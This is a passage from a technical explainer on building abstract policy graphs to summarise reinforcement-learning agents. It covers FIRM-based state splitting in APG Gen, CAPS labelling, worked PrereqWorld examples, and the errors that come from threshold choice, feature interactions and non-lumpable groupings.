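# Abstract policy graphs built from feature importance, and layered policy summaries with readable labels

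## What a policy graph shows and what is needed to build one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. For large problems the policy is usually a neural network, so people can't understand the rule just by reading it.

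An abstract policy graph is a diagram of such a policy. Each node is a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives an action and the chance that it leads to another group. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced these graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, along with a way to build one for an agent that is already trained. In *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) labeled the nodes in plain words so that people with no training in the field could use the graph.

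Policy graphs are meant to show where an agent's actions lead and what it will do later. A policy itself gives only the next action, so without a graph, a supervisor has to run the agent and watch to find out where that action leads or what the agent will do three or ten steps later.

### A four-item example

Topin and Veloso invented a manufacturing task, PrereqWorld, to test their method. The instance they print in full is small enough to work through by hand. It has four items, and the agent has to make item 1. Items 1 and 2 each require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Making an item uses up its ingredients. The agent can hold at most one of each item, and the run ends when it holds item 1.

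A *state* is a full description of the situation. Here it has four binary features (each 0 or 1), one per item, so 0011 means that the agent holds only items 3 and 4. An *action* is an attempt to make one of the four items. If an ingredient is missing, or the agent already holds the item, the state stays the same. Each action earns a *reward* of −1 if the run continues and 0 if it ends, so the agent does best by finishing in as few actions as possible. States, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task.

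A *policy* may be deterministic, with one action per state, or random, with a probability for each action. The best policy here is deterministic. Starting with nothing, the agent makes item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again because making item 3 used up the first one, and then item 1.

The *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a state if the agent keeps following its policy:

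V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, E is the average over any randomness, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. PrereqWorld sets γ to 1. From 0000 the agent collects −1 three times and then 0, so V(0000) = −3. One step later, V(0001) = −2. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. In 0011, making item 1 has an action value of 0. Making item 2 instead has an action value of −4, because it would use up both ingredients and leave the agent in 0100 with nearly everything still to do.

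A recorded step, such as (0001, make item 3, 0010), is a transition, and a collection of transitions is a *transition sample*. Once the policy is fixed, the sequence of states forms a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this result that also covers random policies and continuous states.

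One can draw a Markov chain with a dot for each state and an arrow for each possible move, but some chains are too large for this to be practical. With 30 items instead of four, PrereqWorld has more than a billion states.

### One decision or a whole policy

Many explanation tools for these agents come from work on image classifiers and explain one decision at a time. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map that marks the parts of the agent's input with the most influence on its action. In state 0001, such a tool would correctly identify item 4 as the reason for making item 3, but it would not show that making item 3 uses up item 4, so the agent must make another item 4 next.

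*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) distinguishes explanations of single decisions from summaries of strategies by time as well as scope. An explanation comes after the decision, while a summary describes in advance how the agent is likely to behave. In the paper's medical example, an explanation would give the reasons an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary would set out a range of patients' conditions and the treatment the agent would assign in each. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent, or how much freedom to give it, needs the summary.

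Some evidence suggests that people cannot work out an agent's overall behaviour from single decisions on their own. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents on four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map and 28.7% with a sentence describing the agent's next action, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy rose to 34.9% with a forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps, and to 53.0% with a video of the agent's behaviour from a similar moment in its training. The video was the only clear success, because the reward forecast helped mainly with one goal, losing a life quickly, which was easy to spot as the only goal with negative rewards. These results favour showing people what comes next,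 though Towers and colleagues did not test a graph.

Video is the main alternative to the graph as a summary of a whole policy. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing clips, picks states where the action values differ widely and shows each with the steps just before and after it. In the four-item example it would pick 0011, where the best action is worth 0 and the worst −4; in every other state the gap is only 1. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran a study with 133 people, using a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids near-duplicate clips, with and without saliency maps laid over the video. Well-chosen clips helped people analyse the agents and tell which one played better. The choice of states mattered more than adding saliency maps, which made no significant difference.

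Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) point out in *SySLLM* that people can watch only a limited number of clips and have to find the pattern in them unaided. A graph summarizes the pattern for the reader. It uses every recorded step, including the dull ones, to show how often each situation leads to each other one. But it doesn't show what the scene looks like, and it merges states that differ in detail. Which format is better probably depends on what the reader wants to know. In a user study, reported in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, Pierson found that how much each kind of explanation helped depended on the context.

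### Abstract states and the graph

Topin and Veloso call a single state of the original environment a *grounded state*, and a group of them an *abstract state*. Ideally, two grounded states belong in the same group if the agent, starting from either, would take about the same actions with about the same probabilities at every later step, not just the next one.

In the four-item example, this condition sorts the eight states in which the run hasn't ended into four groups, because item 2 doesn't affect what the agent does.

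| Abstract state | Grounded states | Action | Value | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: neither item 3 nor item 4 | 0000, 0100 | make item 4 | −3 | B |
| B: item 4 but not item 3 | 0001, 0101 | make item 3 | −2 | C |
| C: item 3 but not item 4 | 0010, 0110 | make item 4 | −1 | D |
| D: items 3 and 4 | 0011, 0111 | make item 1 | 0 | end of run |

Drawn as a diagram, this is an *abstract policy graph*, in which arrows labeled with actions and transition probabilities connect abstract states. Every probability here is 1. The full version of PrereqWorld has a setting for the chance that an ingredient survives being used. If that chance were, say, one half, making item 3 would sometimes leave the agent with item 4, and the arrow from B would split into one to C and one to D, each with probability 0.5. A supervisor can check such a graph for loops, follow the most likely route, or confirm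 that the agent ignores something it should ignore, like item 2.

The graph is exact in this toy case and usually only approximate elsewhere. When transitions involve chance, the grounded states in one group may have different odds of moving on, and the arrow shows their average. Following several arrows in a row also requires the assumption that the next group depends only on the present group. With bad grouping, predictions made this way quickly go wrong. If A and C are merged because the agent makes item 4 in both, and all four grounded states are equally common in the records, half of the transitions out of the merged node go to B and half to D. A reader would then expect an agent that starts with nothing to make item 1 on its second move half the time, although it never does.

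*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, by what they explain and how they do it. It counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain particular stretches of behaviour. Saulières places policy graphs among the surrogate models, which are readable stand-ins for an opaque policy. That class has 34 works, of which 17 use decision trees and nine use graphs. Clips belong to a separate class, with 13 works. The count of nine seems to be an undercount, because the survey lists ASAP, a 2023 method that also draws a Markov chain over groups of states, under methods that make the environment readable. Only 55 of the 238 papers that deal directly with explanation included a user study.

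Language models have since become an alternative. Admoni and colleagues turn an agent's recorded steps into captions and have a language model summarise them. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and identified agents from them at least as well, although a language model can describe behaviour that never happened. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model only to interpret the user's question and assembles the answer from conditions found in the agent's data. Graphs now serve as a baseline for newer methods. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants each used both a side-by-side set of graphs, one per agent, and a summary designed for teams. They answered questions about coordination better with the team summary; with separate graphs,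 a reader has to infer coordination by comparing them.

### What a builder must have

The builder must at least be able to query the policy for an action in any recorded state. Topin and Veloso use these queries to clean the data. Steps saved during training often come from earlier versions of the policy, so their procedure discards every step in which the current policy would act differently. The procedure also assumes a deterministic policy, a restriction that CAPS removes.

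The method also needs a value function, which most training methods produce. Ideally, it would compare the entire futures of two states to decide whether they belong together, but that would take far more computation and data, so it compares their values instead. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. However, two states can have the same expected total reward but quite different futures. The method first separates states by action, which removes some of these false matches but cannot remove them all.

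Third, both methods need a sample of transitions, but unlike several earlier approaches, neither needs a model of how the environment works. For a 15-item PrereqWorld, which has 16,384 states in which the run is still going, Topin and Veloso used 8,192 transitions, half the number of those states. McCalmone and colleagues collected fewer than 500 steps, on different tasks, most of which look smaller. In both methods, the graph has no arrow for behaviour that never occurs in the sample.

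Last, the builder needs terms for describing states. The 2019 method works with binary features, so if the raw state is a speed or a camera image, someone must first convert it into yes-or-no properties, though the value function can still use the raw state. CAPS groups states without this conversion. Its user supplies *predicates*, yes-or-no statements such as "the car is moving fast", which are used only for the labels. A poor set of predicates therefore makes the labels worse but doesn't affect the groups or arrows.

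### From records to a tested graph

With these in hand, the work goes in the following order.

1. **Group the states.** Topin and Veloso sort the recorded steps by action and then keep splitting the groups on whichever feature has the highest importance score. CAPS replaces this with clustering in a tree, which lets the user choose a smaller or larger graph and handles continuous states.
2. **Draw the arrows.** Both methods count how many of the steps that start in one group end in each other group. CAPS borrows the 2019 procedure but writes the actions on the arrows instead of the nodes, since a random policy may take several actions from the same node.
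3. **Label the nodes.** The 2019 method can describe a node by its feature values, for example "items 2 and 3 are present". CAPS adds sentences built from the predicates, and highlights the nodes where the choice of action seems to matter most. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, later extended the approach to counterfactuals, which concern what would have to change for the agent to act differently.
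4. **Test the graph against the agent.** Topin and Veloso checked how well their graphs predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. McCalmone and colleagues measured how often the graph's action matches the agent's, in five environments.
5. **Test the graph on people.** Topin and Veloso had a user study under way when they published. McCalmone and colleagues recruited 120 online workers and compared their labelled graphs with the 2019 kind, with another earlier type of graph, and with no graph at all.

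## Splitting states by the features that matter most

Building an abstract policy graph starts with sorting the agent's states into groups. Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, starts with a few large groups and repeatedly splits them in two. Each split separates the states that have some binary feature from those that lack it, so the quality of the graph depends on which features it splits on. APG Gen picks the feature with the highest score on the Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM). Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) designed FIRM, in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, to explain any trained model that outputs a number.

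### The importance score

For a binary feature and a group of states, the score is

importance = (q0 − q1) × √(p0 × p1)

Here q0 is the average value of the states where the feature is 0 (off), and q1 is the average where it is 1 (on). The feature is off in a share p0 of the group's recorded steps and on in a share p1, so a state that the agent visits often counts for more.

For example, a warning light might be on in 20% of the states in a group. If the average value is −1 with the light off and −6 with it on, the light's importance is (−1 − (−6)) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 5 × 0.4 = 2. The positive sign means that the average value is lower when the light is on. APG Gen uses only the size of the score, and so do the figures below.

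The square root comes from the general definition. Zien and colleagues calculate the average output for each value a feature can take, and define the feature's importance as the standard deviation of those averages. For a feature with two values, the variance is p0 × p1 × (q0 − q1)², and its square root is the formula above, apart from the sign.

The squared score also equals the amount by which splitting on the feature would reduce the variance of value within the group. This connects APG Gen to decision trees, a much older family of methods. CART, a standard algorithm for growing these trees, splits on the feature with the highest squared correlation with the outcome (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024, *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*). Within a single group, this is always the feature with the highest FIRM score. In effect, APG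 Gen grows one such tree for each action, so what researchers have proved about these trees also applies to it.

FIRM compares averages, so a feature's score also reflects the effects of other features correlated with it. Zien and colleagues consider this a strength. In one of their tests, FIRM gave a high score to a DNA motif that appeared mostly in mutated form in the training sequences, because the motif overlapped with shorter pieces that the model did use. In a policy graph, this can be misleading. If the agent in PrereqWorld, the manufacturing task from the previous section, held item 2 in the same recorded states as item 3, the two items would have identical scores. APG Gen might then split on item 2, even though item 2 has no effect on the agent's actions.

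### Why the score uses value

FIRM works with any measure that assigns a number to each state. Topin and Veloso use the value function as an approximation that takes less computation than comparing the whole futures of two states. They present it as a convenient choice and say that another measure could replace it.

Some newer methods are based on actions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains behavior by how much each feature influences the probability of each action. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) imitates an agent with many simple policies, each covering one region of states. It splits a region when the average squared error in the imitated action exceeds a threshold and the current state is far enough from the region's center.

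APG Gen sorts states first by the agent's next action and then by their value. The action alone is not enough for a policy graph, because the agent in the four-item example makes item 4 both when it has nothing and when it has only item 3. Those two states have different values, −3 and −1.

### The algorithm step by step

1. **Filter.** APG Gen drops every recorded step in which the current policy would act differently. In the four-item example, that rules out making item 2 from state 0011.
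2. **Sort by action.** The remaining steps form one group per action.
3. **Score.** APG Gen computes the importance of every feature in every group.
4. **Split.** It finds the highest importance in any group, divides that group by that feature, and scores all the features again in both halves. The feature is now constant in each half, so its importance there is 0 and it can't come up again.
5. **Stop.** It repeats step 4 until no importance in any group exceeds the stopping threshold ε. The groups that remain are the abstract states.

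APG Gen sorts states by action first, so every recorded state ends up in a node with the correct action, whatever the value of ε. A bad grouping harms predictions of where the action leads and what the agent does next. Each group's splits depend only on its own states, so the order in which APG Gen processes the groups doesn't affect the final result unless the builder stops early, say at 20 nodes.

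APG Gen can also record which features it split on, and Topin and Veloso use that record to describe each node. They infer that the agent is indifferent to the other features, but some of those can matter too, because sorting the states by action hides them. For example, all the states in which the agent makes item 4 lack item 4, so APG Gen never splits that group on item 4 or lists it as relevant. Yet the agent would act differently if it already had item 4. A builder can fix the description by adding the features that are constant throughout the node, though some of them may be constant only by coincidence.

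### Running time

Scoring all the features in a group takes one pass through its recorded steps. At each step, the program evaluates the value function once, then adds 1 to the count and the value to the running sum of each feature that is off. These totals give p0 and q0. The program then gets p1 and q1 from p1 = 1 − p0 and the overall average, which equals p0q0 + p1q1. A constant feature needs its own rule, because the program would otherwise divide by zero. A pass takes about |F| operations per step, where |F| is the number of features.

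Each recorded step goes through one pass at the start and another every time its group splits. Each split fixes one more feature, so a step's group can split at most |F| times. Each pass takes |F| operations per step, so the worst case is about |F|² operations per step, and the total for a sample of |T| steps is proportional to |F|² × |T|.

The rest of the computation is smaller. Sorting by action handles each step once. Finding the group with the highest importance takes at most about |F| operations per split if the program keeps the groups in a suitable queue. There are always fewer splits than steps, because each half of a split contains at least one step.

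The formula gives about 1.8 million operations for a 15-item PrereqWorld and 8,192 transitions, which is trivial for a computer. In large tasks, the sample size is the bigger problem. With 30 items, a sample half as large as the set of unfinished states would have 268 million transitions, and the formula gives about 240 billion operations.

### The four-item example by hand

Topin and Veloso tested on generated PrereqWorld instances with random, non-circular prerequisites. Each run starts in a random state where the agent lacks the target item. The expected number of actions to the goal is within 10% of twice the number of items. The printed four-item instance is easier, averaging 2.5 actions.

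Suppose the sample contains each of the eight unfinished states once. After sorting by action, there are three groups.

| Action | States | Values | Importance of item 2 | Importance of item 3 | Importance of item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make item 4 | 0000, 0100, 0010, 0110 | −3, −3, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| make item 3 | 0001, 0101 | −2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| make item 1 | 0011, 0111 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

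Only item 3 in the first group has a score above zero. The average value in that group is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it, and each of these two parts has a share of 0.5. The importance is therefore 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.

Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in action value between the best action and the second-best. For PrereqWorld they give this as 1, the value lost by wasting one move. In some instances the agent can make two items in either order, so two actions tie for best, and the rule works only if it skips such ties. APG Gen splits a group when a feature's importance exceeds ε. Here the importance is also 1, so the group stays whole and the graph has three nodes.

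This is the bad merge from the previous section, where in the graph an agent with nothing appears to sometimes make item 1 on its second move. At ε = 0.5, APG Gen splits the group on item 3. Every feature's importance is then 0, and the result is the exact four-node graph.

A different sample would not fix the graph at ε = 1. If the steps came from complete runs with random starts, states with item 3 would be three times as common in this group as states without it, because runs that begin with fewer items also pass through the states with item 3. The importance would then be 2 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.87, which is further below the threshold.

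### What ε guarantees

Topin and Veloso justify their choice of ε by interpreting FIRM as the change in value to expect when a feature switches from 0 to 1. If that is right, then once no importance exceeds ε, switching one feature should not be expected to change the value by more than ε. But in the four-item example, adding item 3 changes the value by 2, which is twice ε, in both of the unsplit group's states that lack item 3.

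Zien and colleagues interpret the score differently, as the rise in value over one standard deviation of the feature. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p0 × p1), which is never more than one half. A group therefore splits only if the gap in average value is larger than ε ÷ √(p0 × p1). That is 2ε when the feature is on in half the states, and more in every other case. At ε = 1 the formula gives these figures:

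| Share of states with the feature | √(p0 × p1) | Gap that must be exceeded for a split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 10.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 31.6 |

The 2019 experiments used ε = 1 and still produced consistently correct predictions in 15-item instances without randomness. Those tasks take about 30 actions, so the values within a group are probably further apart than in the four-item case. Other tasks may not have this spread. If a difference of one step matters and the feature is on in half the states, ε has to be below 0.5.

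Another problem is that the guarantee is about changing one feature in each state while everything else stays the same, but FIRM compares the averages of two different sets of states. If a feature raises the value in some states and lowers it in others, the changes can cancel out.

### Features that matter only together

Imagine a robot that always drives forward to a door. It carries a red or a blue key, and the door is red or blue. The robot loses 4 points if the colors differ and none if they match. All four combinations are equally common.

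| Key | Door | Value |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0 |
| red | blue | −4 |
| blue | red | −4 |
| blue | blue | 0 |

The average value is −2 whether the key is red or blue, so the key's importance is 0, and so is the door's. APG Gen therefore leaves all four states in one node even at ε = 0, and the node's average value of −2 is wrong for every state in it. If APG Gen did split on the key, the door would have an importance of 2 in each half and the next splits would separate all four states, but it doesn't make that first split because both features have an importance of 0.

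This is a well-known failure of decision trees. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an outcome that depends on whether two of n features match. A tree with four leaves predicts it perfectly, but a method that scores features one at a time may build a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing.

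Tan and colleagues worked out when the problem arises for outcomes that depend on a few of d binary features, with all combinations equally likely. They code the features as −1 and +1 and write the outcome as a sum of terms, each of which is a feature or a product of features. Greedy splitting, which always takes the split that looks best at that step, usually needs only a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of d if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, but x₁x₂ alone does not, because it adds two features at once. If no such order exists, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. This negative result holds for any stopping threshold and also applies to other methods that judge each feature by itself.

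For the robot, APG Gen would find the pattern if one of the colors also mattered on its own. If a red key were worth 1 extra point with either door, for example, the key would have an importance of 0.5, and the splitting would start with any ε below that.

PrereqWorld can't expose this weakness, because the matching pattern needs a feature that helps in some states and hurts in others, and in PrereqWorld an extra item never makes the remaining task longer under the best policy. Good results on PrereqWorld are therefore no evidence about tasks where things have to match. Separately, Topin and Veloso suspect that the greedy order of splits caused APG Gen to misjudge which features were important in some cases.

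### Rare features

A feature can also matter a great deal but score low because it is rare. Suppose a sensor fault is present in 1% of a group's states and lowers the value by 10. Its importance is 10 × √(0.99 × 0.01) = 0.995. This is below a threshold of ε = 1, so APG Gen doesn't split on the fault and leaves the faulty and healthy states in the same group.

Leaving out a node for the fault is defensible in a summary of average behavior, because the fault changes the group's average value by only 0.1 and the node would cover one state in a hundred. But a supervisor deciding whether to trust the agent may care most about those states.

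Sorting states by action limits the damage, because if the agent reacts to the fault by doing something different, the faulty states go into another group before APG Gen computes any scores. The danger remains when the agent doesn't react to the fault, or reacts only later. An earlier split can also help. If the fault occurs only in rain, and it rains in a tenth of the states, splitting on rain raises the fault's share to 10% of the rainy states and its importance to 3. This only works if rain is important enough to cause a split.

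### Remedies and their cost in nodes

The simplest remedy is to lower ε. This adds one node in the four-item example, but it can add far more because the threshold applies to every feature in every group. Catching a fault that lowers the value by 10 in 0.1% of states requires an ε below 0.316. At ε = 0.31, any feature that is on in half the states causes a split if it shifts the value by more than 0.62. A group with ten independent features that each shift the value by 0.7 would then split into 1,024 nodes, while ε = 1 would leave it as one node.

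ε must also be large enough to exclude importance scores that arise by chance. From the formula, a feature with no effect gets an importance of roughly σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of value in the group and n is the number of recorded steps. With a standard deviation of 2 and 25 steps, this is 0.4, and the highest score among 15 useless features would typically be about twice as large. Groups shrink as they split, which raises these chance scores, so a low ε leads to more and more splits on noise.

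Topin and Veloso found that the number of nodes grew slowly as they added items to PrereqWorld, while Liu and colleagues warn that the graphs can quickly become too large in bigger environments and with random policies. Both can be true, since many items in a PrereqWorld instance may be irrelevant to the goal. In the extreme case, a graph has a separate node for each recorded state. McCalmone and colleagues describe the 2019 method as an attempt to memorize pairs of states and actions.

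Lowering ε does not help in the example of the robot with the key, because the scores there are exactly zero. The direct fix is to add a joint feature, "the key matches the door." Its importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and splitting on it gives two nodes, one for a match and one for a mismatch. This is better than splitting on the key and then the door, which gives two pairs of identical nodes that APG Gen has no step to merge.

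Fifteen features form 105 pairs, and adding a joint feature for each pair multiplies the worst-case running time by 64. Joint features can also displace simpler ones. Under the formulas of Zien and colleagues, if two independent features matter equally and their effects simply add up, the feature "both are on" scores about 15% higher than either feature alone. APG Gen would choose it first and give the node a more complicated description than necessary.

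Other researchers keep the single features and change how they choose among them:

- **Credit for combinations.** Blanc and colleagues score a feature by its correlation with the outcome both alone and in small sets with other features, giving less weight to larger sets. Their method has a guarantee for every yes-or-no outcome when all combinations of features are equally likely, but the guarantee allows a tree much larger than the best one, and the computation grows steeply with the size of the sets.
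- **Looking ahead.** *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes LicketySPLIT, which judges a split by how well a greedy tree would do after it. On a problem where plain greedy splitting does barely better than a coin toss, LicketySPLIT is almost always right.
- **Flipping the feature.** *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that scoring by influence, or how much the outcome depends on flipping one feature, produces the ideal four-leaf tree in the matching case. This is close to what Topin and Veloso took FIRM to measure. In the robot example, a flip of either color changes the value by 4 in every state. The builder would have to evaluate the value function on altered states, some of which may be impossible or unlike anything in training.

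In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose a whole set of features at once. They measure the distance between two states by the largest difference in action value over all actions. Their method looks for the set of a given size that minimizes the total distance between states with the same values for every feature in the set. For the robot, the best set of two is the key and the door, even though neither is useful by FIRM's standard.

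One of the methods that Raman and colleagues compared with their joint method is close to APG Gen's rule. It takes the actions into account and keeps adding the feature that most reduces the variation in action values. When the features were read without error, the joint method beat that method and two others in four of five environments. Its margin over the best of them ranged from 5% in the game Boxing to 159% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. It did poorly in Pong. These results are only indirect evidence about graphs, because Raman and colleagues measured the reward of new policies trained on the chosen features. Their method also uses one list of features for all states, whereas APG Gen can use different features in different groups. A list of k features can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations, although the agents they studied reached only a small part of them.

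The last option is to reweight the sample. If each state with the sensor fault counts 11 times, the fault's share rises from 1% to 10% and its importance from 0.995 to 3. APG Gen then splits on the fault at ε = 1. This adds one node for the fault, plus any from further splits that the new weights cause. Reweighting can help even in the robot example. If the state with a red key and a red door counts five times, the importance of each color rises from 0 to 0.58, and at ε = 0.5 the group splits into four nodes.

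But the builder has to suspect which states matter before choosing the weights, and random changes to the data are not a dependable substitute, as *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows for greedy trees in general. The weights should apply only to grouping the states. The builder has to use the original counts for the arrows, because weighted counts would make a rare fault look common.

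## Drawing the arrows and reading the graph

Once the groups are set, the builder draws the arrows by counting recorded steps. Topin and Veloso first make a lookup table that gives the group of every state from which a recorded step starts. Then they go through each group's steps. In a group with 50 steps, each step adds 1/50 to the arrow from that group to the group of the state it reached. The number on an arrow is therefore the share of the starting group's recorded steps that follow that arrow.

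Steps that finish a run lead to an extra end node, whose only arrow leads back to itself with probability 1. This arrow is there because the probabilities out of every node in a Markov chain must add up to 1, and it doesn't represent anything the agent does. All endings share this node, so a robot's crash and its arrival at the goal look the same unless the builder gives each its own node. Runs cut off by a time limit shouldn't lead to an end node, because the agent would have carried on.

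In the four-item example at ε = 1, APG Gen leaves three groups, one per action. If the sample contains each of the eight unfinished states once, counting gives this transition matrix:

| From | to "make item 4" | to "make item 3" | to "make item 1" | to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make item 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| make item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| make item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

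In the first row, the states without item 3 lead to "make item 3" and the states with it lead to "make item 1".

The lookup table may have no entry for a state that a step reaches, because the sample has no usable step from that state. This can happen, for example, when the only recorded step from there came from an older policy and the filter removed it. The published pseudocode doesn't cover this case. The builder can query the policy for its action in that state and then follow the recorded splits down to a group.

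Small groups can also leave arrows out of the graph. If an outcome has a true chance of 5%, a group with 25 independent recorded steps has a 28% chance of missing it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) count transitions in much the same way for agents in a cooking game. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, they explain that more detailed nodes give the reader more information but have fewer observations each, and that the situations that most need explaining are often rare.

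### What the Markov assumption adds

A single arrow describes the sample. If the next group depends only on the present one (the Markov assumption), the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities along it.

In the three-node graph the assumption is false, as the predictions from the "make item 4" node show:

| Action | Graph | Agent starting in 0000 | Agent starting in 0010 |
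|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | make item 4 | make item 4 | make item 4 |
| 2nd | make item 3 (50%) or item 1 (50%) | make item 3 | make item 1 |
| 3rd | make item 4 (50%) or finished (50%) | make item 4 | finished |
| 4th | make item 3 (25%), make item 1 (25%) or finished (50%) | make item 1 | finished |

If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the node's four states, the graph's figures for the first three actions are right on average. The fourth row is still wrong, because the agent never makes item 3 a second time.

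The error comes from a false loop. In the graph, the agent can go from "make item 4" to "make item 3" and back any number of times. The real agent does this at most once, because it comes back holding item 3. Let x be the average number of remaining actions that the graph predicts from "make item 4". After two actions, the run is equally likely each time to be over or back at the same node, so x = 2 + x/2 and x = 4. The true average is 3, since two of the states need four actions and the other two need two. From "make item 3", the graph predicts 5 actions, while the agent always needs 3.

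Splitting the group on item 3, as APG Gen does at ε = 0.5, removes the loop and makes the chain exact.

In general, a graph is exact from any starting state if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to each of the other groups. Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a small example of a grouping that isn't lumpable. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a next leads from 2a to state 3 and from 2b to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the chance that action a leads to state 3 is 1 or 0, depending on the previous action. Any single number on the arrow from the merged state to state 3 is therefore a weighted average, and the definition of a merged model doesn't specify the weights. In a policy graph, each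 state is weighted by how often it appears in the sample.

Those weights are fixed, but the real mix of states in a group usually changes over time, as Michel and Siegle (2024) note in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*. The "make item 4" group may be an even mix at the start of a run, but an agent that returns to it always has item 3. Michel and Siegle prove that, apart from any error in the starting mix, the total error in the predicted state probabilities grows by at most a fixed amount per step. For the three-node graph that amount is 1, and the worst possible error is 2, so this bound is useless after two steps. A finer bound multiplies each node's error by the predicted probability of being there. For runs that start from an even mix in "make item 4", it limits the total error to at most 1, however long the run. All of this error arises on the arrow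 from "make item 3" back to "make item 4", where the graph loses the information that the agent holds item 3.

Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, study similar averaging for continuous-time chains. They give all states in a group equal weight, and stress that this is a reference choice, not a claim about how the chain enters the group. In their four-state example, the chance of ending in a particular final state is 7/8 from the real starting state and 3/4 from the state merged with it, but the merged chain gives 5/6 for both.

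Topin and Veloso describe an ideal grouping in which all states in a group have about the same chance of each action at every later step. Even this grouping doesn't guarantee an exact chain when the environment involves chance. For example, an agent might press the same button in two states. From the first, a coin toss decides whether it then turns left twice or right twice. From the second, the toss decides between left-right and right-left. The chance of a left turn is one half at both steps in both cases, so the two states may share a node. If they are equally common, the graph gives each of the four sequences a 25% chance, though only two are possible from either state.

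### Finding a group that mixes different states

Topin and Veloso point out that when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, every transition probability should be 0 or 1, so a good graph has no branching. If two arrows leave one node, its states lead to different groups, so a builder can easily spot the fault in the "make item 4" node.

To repair it, the builder lists the steps behind each arrow and looks for a feature that separates one arrow's steps from another's. Here, all the steps to "make item 3" start without item 3, and all the steps to "make item 1" start with it. Splitting a node can cause new branching in the nodes that lead to it, so the builder must repeat the check and, in the worst case, ends up with a node for every state.

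Branching can be genuine in a random environment. For example, the branch at "make item 3" is genuine if ingredients have a one-half chance of surviving use. The branch at "make item 4" would look the same in the diagram, but it disappears when the builder separates the steps by item 3.

Complete runs also show whether the agent's next move from a node depends on the node it came from. In the deterministic example, an agent that reaches "make item 4" from "make item 3" always continues to "make item 1", although the arrow for that move shows a probability of 50%.

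The average length of a run is a poor check on the graph. If the sample consists of complete runs from random starts, states with item 3 make up three quarters of the "make item 4" group, and its arrows change to 25% and 75%. The graph then predicts an average of 2.67 actions for runs that start in that node and 3.67 for runs that start in "make item 3", but the true average is 3 for both. Over all starting states the errors cancel, and the graph gives exactly the true average of 2.5. The overall average always matches when the sample consists of complete runs, because the counts reproduce the average number of visits to each node.

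Some branching is harmless. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor of five cells that form a single node. Four of the five steps stay inside the node, so the node has an arrow to itself with probability 0.8. A reader will correctly understand that the robot keeps driving until it leaves the corridor, even though the graph wrongly shows a 20% chance of leaving from the first cell. Five separate nodes would be exact but would make the diagram longer for little gain.

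### Predicting actions, checking for loops and checking that a feature does not matter

Topin and Veloso propose these three uses for a finished graph, and each requires something different of the groups.

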